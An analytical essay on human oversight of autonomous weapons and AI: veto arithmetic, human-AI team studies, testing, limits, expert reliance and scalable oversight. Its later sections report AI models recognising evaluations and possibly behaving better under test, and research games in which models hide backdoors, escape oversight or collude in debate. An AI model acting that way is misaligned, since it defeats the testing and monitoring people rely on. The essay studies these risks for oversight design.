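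An operator in a moral crumple zone can be partly to blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. She might have braked in time if she had been watching the road, so some of the blame was fair. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish argues that the blame fell mostly on her, although engineers had made the car unable to stop by itself and managers had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

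Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the malfunction, except from patients who reported pain. Perhaps people are easier to blame when they had many warning signs, because it looks as if they should have known what to do.

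### When a veto improves results

An overseer with real power can also make results worse. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and an overseer rejects a share *h* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs. Assume for now that rejecting an error puts it right, that rejecting a correct output produces an error, and that all errors cost the same. The error rate with the overseer is then

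*e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first term counts the errors she misses and the second counts the correct outputs she spoils. Her veto helps only if she corrects more than she spoils:

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, or equivalently *e* > *f* / (*f* + *h*).

An overseer who rejects 60 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of correct outputs has a break-even point of 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 per cent. The table shows what she does to 1,000 outputs. The last column is instead based on the assumption that letting an error through is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct output, as it might be if the outputs were proposed strikes.

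| System's error rate | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Error rate with the veto | Total cost at ten to one, without and with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 16.0% | 2,000 → 880 |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 13.0% | 1,000 → 490 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 11.5% | 500 → 295 |
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 10.6% | 200 → 178 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 10.3% | 100 → 139 |

When the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the operator reduces the error rate to 16 per cent. When it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, she raises the rate to 10.6 per cent. Her judgement is no worse, but nearly all the outputs she could change are already correct.

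If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, the condition becomes 10 × *e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, and the break-even error rate for the machine falls to about 1.6 per cent. An overseer can therefore be much less accurate than the machine and still do some good. When the machine's error rate is 2 per cent, she makes roughly five times as many mistakes as it would make alone, but nearly all of hers are missed strikes.

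An overseer who can't tell errors from correct outputs rejects both at the same rate, so *h* equals *f*. If letting an error through is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct output, her vetoes do more good than harm once the system's error rate exceeds about 9 per cent. For a weapon that is wrong one time in five, cancelling half the strikes at random is therefore better than cancelling none. Switching the weapon off is better still, because at that error rate its strikes do more harm than good on average. A veto is worth more than an off switch only if the overseer has some ability to pick out the errors.

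A good overseer could also adjust to the system's record. If the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, all errors are equally serious and she still catches 60 per cent of the system's errors, she does more good than harm only if she rejects fewer than about 1.2 per cent of its correct outputs. She should therefore object only when she is very sure, which will probably mean she catches fewer errors. To judge how sure she needs to be, she has to know roughly how often the system is wrong and how often she is.

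The formula counts all wrongful strikes equally, so it may undervalue the overseer. A strike on a building with a red cross on its roof would be a terrible mistake, but an easy one to recognise. An overseer who caught only mistakes like this would be worth having even if she also rejected many lawful strikes. However, grave errors don't always look unusual, as with the school in Minab, which was still listed as a military site.

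### Where stopping is not safe

A weaker overseer's veto is still useful when stopping is safe and acting wrongly would do grave harm. A planned strike on a warehouse is a good example, because the warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow. In missile defence, however, rejecting a correct engagement lets the missile through. If that does ten times as much harm as a wrongful shot, the error rate at which the same overseer's veto breaks even rises to 62.5 per cent, and nobody would use a system that was wrong so often.

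A wrongful shot can be just as grave, as the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655 show. If the two errors are equally serious, the break-even point returns to 14 per cent. Real systems may sometimes be mistaken more often than that. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of those eleven engagements were mistaken, even with operators involved. A better veto might have saved the aircraft, but the crew who shot down the Tornado had too little time and information to match the overseer in the table, who rejects false alarms six times as often as real missiles.

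A driver who rejects her car's steering has to steer it herself, and at 100 kilometres an hour the car travels about 28 metres every second. Rejecting an error therefore corrects it only if she also does the right thing next. If she manages this only half the time, her break-even point rises from 14 to 25 per cent.

On an ordinary stretch of road this matters less, because a driver who takes the wheel unnecessarily usually just drives on, with almost no harm done. Her veto is therefore useful if she uses it early, before an emergency leaves her only dangerous options. According to Elish, Google's self-driving car project changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in the most difficult situations.

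### What experiments found about people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks less dangerous than war. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an overseer with a veto does.

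Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time in both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, and people and the AI together scored 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, and people and the AI together scored 90 per cent. So for every 100 reviews, people's changes introduced four more errors than they corrected. For every 100 bird photographs, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

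The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. This hypothesis fits the example of the club player supervising a chess program. Her weakness at chess also makes her bad at recognising the program's few bad moves.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and drew on 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That figure is based on the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction,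 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. Still, the newer result makes it hard to argue that people did badly in the earlier experiments only because the AI was primitive.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests dividing the work between the overseer and the system rather than having her second-guess everything. She could have the final say where she has information the system lacks, such as the village elder's warning about a funeral procession, and leave identifying vehicles to the system if it is better at that.

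None of these averages shows that a veto over a weapon is useless. The experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, so their results don't show whether people prevented the few errors that would have mattered most.

People in these studies also had little opportunity to learn when to intervene. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, human–AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but that estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no benefit.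 No study had compared groups with and without feedback, so the difference may have another cause.

A benefit from feedback would fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting quick judgements. An officer who rejects a strike may never get any.

Judges who use risk scores to decide whether to jail a defendant can also override an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed the score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while other recent research found frequent overriding. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice on sentencing. Being Black was associated with a longer sentence, which suggests that some overrides reflected prejudice. But some judges in a sample of 62 did better than the algorithm, perhaps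 because they were good at picking out what mattered from information it didn't have. A right to override therefore lets people act on their prejudices as well as their special knowledge.

### Drivers who felt in control

If an overseer can't tell how good her interventions are, her sense of being in control may be misleading. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers did with how they felt. At Delft University of Technology, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and overtook other vehicles on a simulated country road. The speed was fixed at 50 kilometres an hour, and they controlled only the steering. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

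The drivers used two kinds of steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the automation's force. In traded control, the automation gave up control completely when the driver applied enough force, and resumed steering after the driver stopped. After each drive, the drivers rated several statements on a scale from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that they felt responsible.

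Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came less close to a collision. But slower reactions went with higher ratings for sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Complacency, where confident drivers pay less attention, doesn't fit as an explanation because shared control seemed to produce both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. The researchers suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which may make them feel more in control.

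Drivers were also more likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when its steering conflicted less with theirs, even though it was following a recorded path and could not adapt to them. They felt responsible under both kinds of steering, apparently because the researchers had told them that they had to intervene. George and colleagues connect this with the concern that people hold drivers responsible for accidents those drivers could not have prevented. It seems that drivers may blame themselves for such accidents as readily as other people blame them.

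The experiment was small, and its participants, aged 23 to 36, came mostly from the university. They had also been warned that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive, so the results are weak evidence of how a driver would respond after forty uneventful trips. The drivers could always see a danger that the automation had missed. The researchers leave for future work the case in which the automation outperforms the driver, for example by detecting a vehicle in her blind spot.

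Even so, the results are a good reason not to certify a system as controllable just because its operators say they feel in control. A better test would be to plant errors among the system's outputs and count how many errors and how many correct outputs the operators reject. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

### What is left of the veto

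A ship's crew can't usefully veto each shot at incoming missiles, but it can switch the guns off when an airliner approaches and no attack is under way. Switching them off then is fairly safe, and the crew has time to find reasons for doing so. When real-time supervision is impossible, Boardman and McNeish suggest that commanders set criteria in advance for when the system should abort, much as in Devitt's advance control directive.

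Sampling can give an officer grounds for intervening when she has too many decisions to check. Suppose she can check only 72 of the program's 720 proposals in a shift and picks them at random. If the program is normally wrong about one proposal in twenty, she should find three or four mistakes. At that error rate, she would find ten or more in fewer than one shift in 200, so finding ten would give her a strong reason to suspend the whole program. She will still miss most of the mistakes in an ordinary shift.

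Opacity does the least damage when people can see a failure before it causes harm. The drivers in Delft didn't need to know why the car was heading for a motorcyclist. The Therac-25 technicians, by contrast, saw a display that wrongly reported no dose, and patients complained of pain only after the machine had harmed them.

An overseer's role is narrowest when the system is far more competent than she is. She can use her veto to prevent grave and irreversible acts when waiting is safe, or when she knows something the system doesn't. But when a program manages a region's reservoirs, keeping a gate shut may flood a town, so an engineer who can't judge whether the gate should open has no safe default.

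If the system changes, an overseer may keep using her veto as before even though doing so no longer helps. Suppose an update reduces the system's error rate from 20 to 2 per cent. If all errors are equally harmful, the overseer in the table did some good before the update but does considerable harm after it. She still rejects about a tenth of the correct outputs and catches the same share of the errors as before, so unless someone tells her how often she was right, she has no reason to think anything is wrong.

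## Whether testing, limits and expert help can replace understanding

An overseer who can't tell whether a particular output is right may still have good grounds for relying on the system. Engineers may have tested it thousands of times, or its use may be limited to tasks where a mistake would do little harm. People who know more than she does may have approved it, or another machine may be checking its work. Most people rely on technology on grounds like these. Lift passengers, for example, usually know nothing about the brakes but can reasonably trust them.

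### A tested record

Testing is attractive because it measures performance directly. If a weapon has correctly identified 300 targets in 300 attempts, that result is a fact even if its engineers are wrong about how it works.

A run without failures limits how unreliable a system is likely to be. Suppose it fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time, set

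(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. They call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to the officer who receives 720 proposals in a shift.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Mistakes per shift at that rate |
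|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 72 |
| 300 | 1% | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 0.007 |

So a system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still make seven mistakes in every shift. One failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on its failure rate to about 1.6 per cent.

Ruling out very rare failures in this way takes a long time. At ten minutes each, 300,000 trials would take almost six years of continuous testing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American safety standard under which a nuclear reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. To show this from the operating record alone, reactors would have to run for a combined 30,000 years without such an accident. The world's reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and several have melted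 down. Engineers instead estimate the risk from how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another, so they have to know how the plant works.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose testers ran 290 of the 300 trials in clear weather and ten in fog. The bound for clear weather is still about 1 per cent, but ten trials can't rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent in fog. If the commander mostly uses the weapon in fog, she can't rely on the overall figure of 1 per cent. Three hundred trials with the same truck on the same road would be even less informative, because they would be close to one trial repeated.

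A system that performs well on average can still fail often against an enemy. If one situation in 100,000 fools the system, an enemy who discovers it will create that situation as often as possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists deception and hacking among the dangers of war in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025). It adds that weapons may interact in unforeseen ways, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

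Modifying the system also undermines the record, which covers only the version that engineers tested. The ICRC says states must carry out a new legal review if a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, including a change caused by machine learning. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, calls for a review only when a modification has a significant impact on those functions or on the weapon's expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted the group to delete "significant" because it considered the word too permissive. Nobody can safely call a change insignificant without some idea of what it affects. But if engineers had to repeat 300,000 trials after every small correction, they might stop making corrections.

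Some systems may also behave differently because they are being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading AI models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and this had become more common according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test only makes people more confident in a wrong result. After the Review Conference in November, the Red Cross warned that AI systems were showing a potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

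Testers can respond by varying the conditions, hiring people to attack the system, and continuing to count failures once it is in service. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a requirement for tests in realistic and variable environments. Such tests provide much better evidence than a long run on an empty range, but someone has to decide what to vary. A tester has to suspect that the weather matters before thinking to photograph the tanks again in sunshine. Good testing therefore depends on some understanding of the system, although the overseer need not have it.

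### Limits on what the system may do

A commander who doubts a weapon's record can limit the harm that a failure could do. The ICRC argues for limits because she doesn't know in advance what the weapon will strike, but must satisfy herself before activating it that any strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. In most places there are far too many possible strikes for anyone to do this. Strict limits reduce the possibilities enough for a person to think them through.

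The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also limit how long a weapon operates, over how wide an area and for how many engagements, and would allow its use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The table shows how each limit affects the user's knowledge.

| Limit | What the user no longer has to predict | What she still has to know |
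|---|---|---|
| Targets that are military by nature | Whether a target will become civilian before the strike | How well the sensors tell such targets from civilian objects |
| Area | What happens outside the boundary | What keeps the weapon inside it |
| Duration | What happens after the weapon stops | What stops it, and what may change before then |
| Number of engagements | How many times it might repeat a mistake | How much harm one strike could do |
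| No civilians present | Whether it can recognise civilians | That the place is empty and will stay so |

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature helps because they stay military and sensors often recognise them more easily. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine with a utility truck that soldiers have taken over. A weapon is unlikely to confuse the submarine with a merchant ship, but the truck may look exactly like the trucks in which civilians are fleeing. Limits on area and duration reduce the chance that someone arrives unexpectedly, as in the arrival-rate example.

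Some limits work without any understanding of how the system makes decisions. A drone with three missiles can't make a fourth strike, and one with fuel for ten minutes can't fly for an hour. The commander can work out the most it could do from its hardware alone. But an instruction to attack only tanks depends on the software that recognises tanks. A boundary on a digital map depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which an enemy may be able to falsify. In those cases the commander relies on the system to enforce the limit, so she needs to know when it might fail.

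The ICRC says that users must understand a weapon's sensors, the description of its targets, and its possible effects, including the risks of malfunction and enemy deception. It does not offer limits as a replacement for this understanding, which it compares with the knowledge a soldier needs about a guided bomb. Smoke may block the guidance of a bomb that follows a laser, and an enemy may send false signals to one that follows satellites. A soldier could learn this without studying neural networks.

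The ICRC goes further and would ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. It likens using one to firing blind. The comparison is convincing for a weapon that searches a town, but less so for an opaque weapon that operates for ten minutes in a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships. Any ship it struck would be a lawful target, so it is hard to see why the commander would have to explain why it struck that one. The ICRC could reply that a ship might surrender or a fishing boat might enter the area, and that weapons aren't always used in the settings they were designed for. In its 2026 working paper, it makes a similar point, that police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire autonomous weapons that target people.

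States have tried to limit one simple autonomous weapon, the landmine. A 1980 protocol restricted its use, but states soon judged the restrictions inadequate. In 1996 they added rules on fencing and monitoring minefields and on how long some mines could remain active. Most states still thought this was not enough for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. The ban doesn't cover mines that target vehicles. This history shows that legal limits may protect people badly from a weapon that reacts to anyone who comes near. It isn't evidence that limits fail for opaque weapons in particular, because the mechanism of a mine was never hard to understand.

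Limits have had more success elsewhere. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not prohibit a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one meets certain conditions, such as detecting and engaging a single target object and being able to destroy and deactivate itself. States accepted this combination of limits only for weapons that aim at objects.

Another weakness is that people can set limits only against harms they have thought of. Suppose engineers who can't follow the reservoir system's decisions cap how much water it may release in an hour. The cap prevents a sudden flood downstream but not a slow decline in water levels, which would need a separate limit. The cap might even cause a disaster if the system had to empty a basin quickly before a record storm. To choose good limits, the engineers need to know a great deal about rivers, even if they know little about the system.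 If they restrict the system to changes they could have worked out themselves, they lose most of its advantage over them.

A technical safeguard does not excuse a person from taking other precautions. According to the ICRC, a self-deactivation mechanism does not in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the commander to use a slower one that allows intervention, where feasible.

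### Other people's knowledge

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that detects enemy soldiers in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that they will reach a residential district in fifteen seconds and prompts its operator to approve a strike. With one second left and the operator still thinking, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that people should not ask only whether the operator had control, because developers had shaped how the drone behaved and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

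She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and the engagement itself. During an engagement, even the display's wording can affect an operator, who may respond differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not. In the earlier stages, specialists have months to consider questions that nobody could answer in fifteen seconds.

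Trabucco's story supports her point about design. Someone must have built the drone to fire if the operator did not answer. A designer who made it hold fire instead would have saved six people without knowing anything about that road. However, neither the designer nor the planner could know who would be near the vehicle that day. Trabucco wants people to look for meaningful human control at each stage, but she does not claim that the stages add up to it.

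The philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on other people's knowledge in his 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence". One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argued for roughly this principle:

If A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe *p*, then A has good reasons to believe *p*.

On Hardwig's principle, a commander can rely on a test engineer and have good reasons to believe that a weapon doesn't mistake ambulances for military trucks, even if she hasn't seen the test data. If she insisted on checking everything herself, she would probably do it badly and end up with worse beliefs.

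Her trust has to rest on more than the engineer's title. Hardwig stressed in a later article that anyone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's character, including his honesty and his sense of what he doesn't know. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2001 that a layperson can often check an expert indirectly. The commander could find out whether this engineer's earlier warnings proved right, whether testers outside the company agree with him, and whether he would lose money by reporting a fault.

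Such trust can amount to knowledge if it depends on whether the expert is reliable. If the commander would have believed the engineer just as firmly had he never run the tests, she is like the tennis fan watching last year's final. She may be right about the weapon, but only by luck. If a missing test report would have made her refuse the weapon, her trust is much closer to knowledge.

Hardwig's principle does not help when the expert has no good reasons either. The designers of an opaque learning system may know little more about its future behaviour than that it passed their tests. A commander who trusts them is then relying on those test results at second hand, and when conditions change, her trust is no better founded than the results are. The ICRC requires the legal reviewer, too, to be able to anticipate how a weapon will operate, so that at least one person who approves it has this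 knowledge.

Even when all the relevant knowledge exists, people have to bring it together. Suppose a test engineer knows that a weapon confuses ambulances with trucks at dusk, and a commander knows that ambulances use a certain road at dusk. Neither knows that the weapon is dangerous to use on that road at dusk. An instruction like the programmers' warning about buses would solve the problem. Without one, the person making the decision can lack necessary knowledge that others in the organisation have, as happened with the analyst's note about the site in Minab.

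Other people's knowledge can replace a commander's understanding of the weapon better than it can replace her awareness of the situation. Engineers can test in advance how a sensor behaves in smoke, but they can't know who will be in a courtyard two years later. The ICRC says that the information behind an attack must be up to date and that people must keep collecting it until the launch, and afterwards where feasible. The commander can get some of that information from others, but only from people who are watching the courtyard.

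### Help from other machines

When no human expert can judge a system's work, another machine might help. AI researchers call methods that could let a weaker overseer, human or machine, supervise a stronger AI "scalable oversight". In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either decides between them.

Debate could work because checking one disputed step is often easier than answering a whole question. When a chess program gives up its queen, a second program might try to show the reply that refutes the sacrifice, and the first would have to answer it. The club player would then follow one line of play instead of thousands, perhaps to a position he can judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proof of this idea by Irving and colleagues from 2018. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle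 what computer scientists believe is a far larger class of problems than it could solve alone. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the proof doesn't establish how well debate will work in practice.

Engels and colleagues tested oversight through four games. In each, AI models in the role of "Houdini" tried to defeat oversight, and models in the role of "Guard" tried to stop them. In debate, both debaters counted as Houdinis and the judge as the Guard. The researchers rated them with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

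P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven. The researchers also took a rating of each model's general ability from a public website where people compare the answers of different models. They could then estimate how well oversight would work against a system whose general ability was rated 400 points above that of its first overseer.

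| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

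The figure for debate is hardly better than chance, although it is much higher than the others. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas an overseer who played the other games at random would almost never win.

The estimates already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. A smaller gap makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59 per cent. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that worked best for each game. They also point out that the risk builds up if people have to repeat the whole process. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control each time, the chance of still being in control falls below half by the seventh round.

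The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers extrapolated them from fitted lines, treated the steps as independent, and told the models to play deceptive roles. They think humans would often have found the hidden faults obvious. They also assumed in all the games that the stronger system wants to escape oversight, and a system that merely makes mistakes might be much easier to supervise. But in the debate game they assumed that the debaters oppose each other, when two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

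More encouragingly, greater general ability improved the overseers' play more than their opponents' in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponents more, as stronger models were more likely to write faults that worked, though they hid them no better. People may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study in which weak models could usefully judge strong ones in some settings but failed when the gap in ability became too large. The paper itself addresses when to apply oversight, and offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, people and an AI agent can keep oversight to a minimum without giving up safety guarantees.

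Someone must still have grounds to trust the helper. Suppose a second AI tells a reservoir engineer that it is safe to open a gate. If she trusts the AI because it passed tests, she has to ask whether the test conditions resemble tonight's. If she trusts it because a third AI approved it, she needs a reason to trust the third. She could instead use a simple program that she fully understands, but it may be too weak to judge the decision. Engels and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that the first overseer is trustworthy, which an engineer running a real dam can't simply assume.

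The engineer could test the helper by planting errors, but only errors that people can recognise. A helper that caught all of them might still miss the kind that neither she nor her colleagues would notice. If the helper shares training data with the system it checks, both may make the same mistakes, just as a second drone with the same camera and software might repeat the first one's mistakes.

It is better for the regress to end in evidence people can check than in trust in a helper. Before the attack on Minab, a program could have shown an officer the 2017 satellite image, with its new walls and entrances, next to an older picture of the site. She would hardly have needed to trust the program, because she could have compared the pictures herself. If the program had reported only that it found no problem, she would have had only its reputation to rely on. This kind of help depends on the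 person being able to interpret the evidence, so it suits an officer who lacks time better than an engineer who lacks the skill to judge the decision.

### Control or justified reliance

An overseer who depends on tests, experts and other machines may be in much the same position as an airline passenger, who is justified in relying on the aircraft but doesn't control it. The passenger has excellent reasons to expect a safe landing, because the airline has a long record, the aircraft has limits built into its design, inspectors have examined it, and computers check one another during the flight.

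Trabucco argues that the law of war requires weapons to comply with the law but does not explicitly require human control. If a weapon passes a proper legal review, she sees little reason to think that control is a further legal duty. On this view, a commander with strong evidence that a weapon will act lawfully may not need anything more. Türkiye's delegate had taken a similar position in Geneva when joining the consensus.

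Campaigners and the Red Cross want the user to know more than that. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group that an adequate understanding of a system's effects where people use it is a key component of meaningful human control. The ICRC argues that a user who can't understand, predict or explain what a weapon does lacks control over its effects. In its August 2026 working paper, it also called the testing and predictability requirements essential to making human control meaningful, treating them as a way for people to gain the knowledge they need.

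The comparison with the passenger is slightly unfair to a commander, because she decides whether to use the weapon, where, and for how long. Suppose testers tell her that it fails in fog, and she keeps it on the ground when fog comes in. She has some control over its use, because the testers' knowledge has led her to change what the weapon does in the way she wanted. If she would have launched it whatever the testers had found, she is only relying on the weapon, however good it turns out to be.

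Limits can give a commander more control than a test record does, because she sets them for her own reasons and the physical ones hold even if she is wrong about the software. But if she confines an opaque weapon to ten square kilometres, she still doesn't decide what it will strike there. This may hardly matter when the only objects in the area are incoming missiles. If the area contains a village, she has left the weapon the decision that most needs her judgement.
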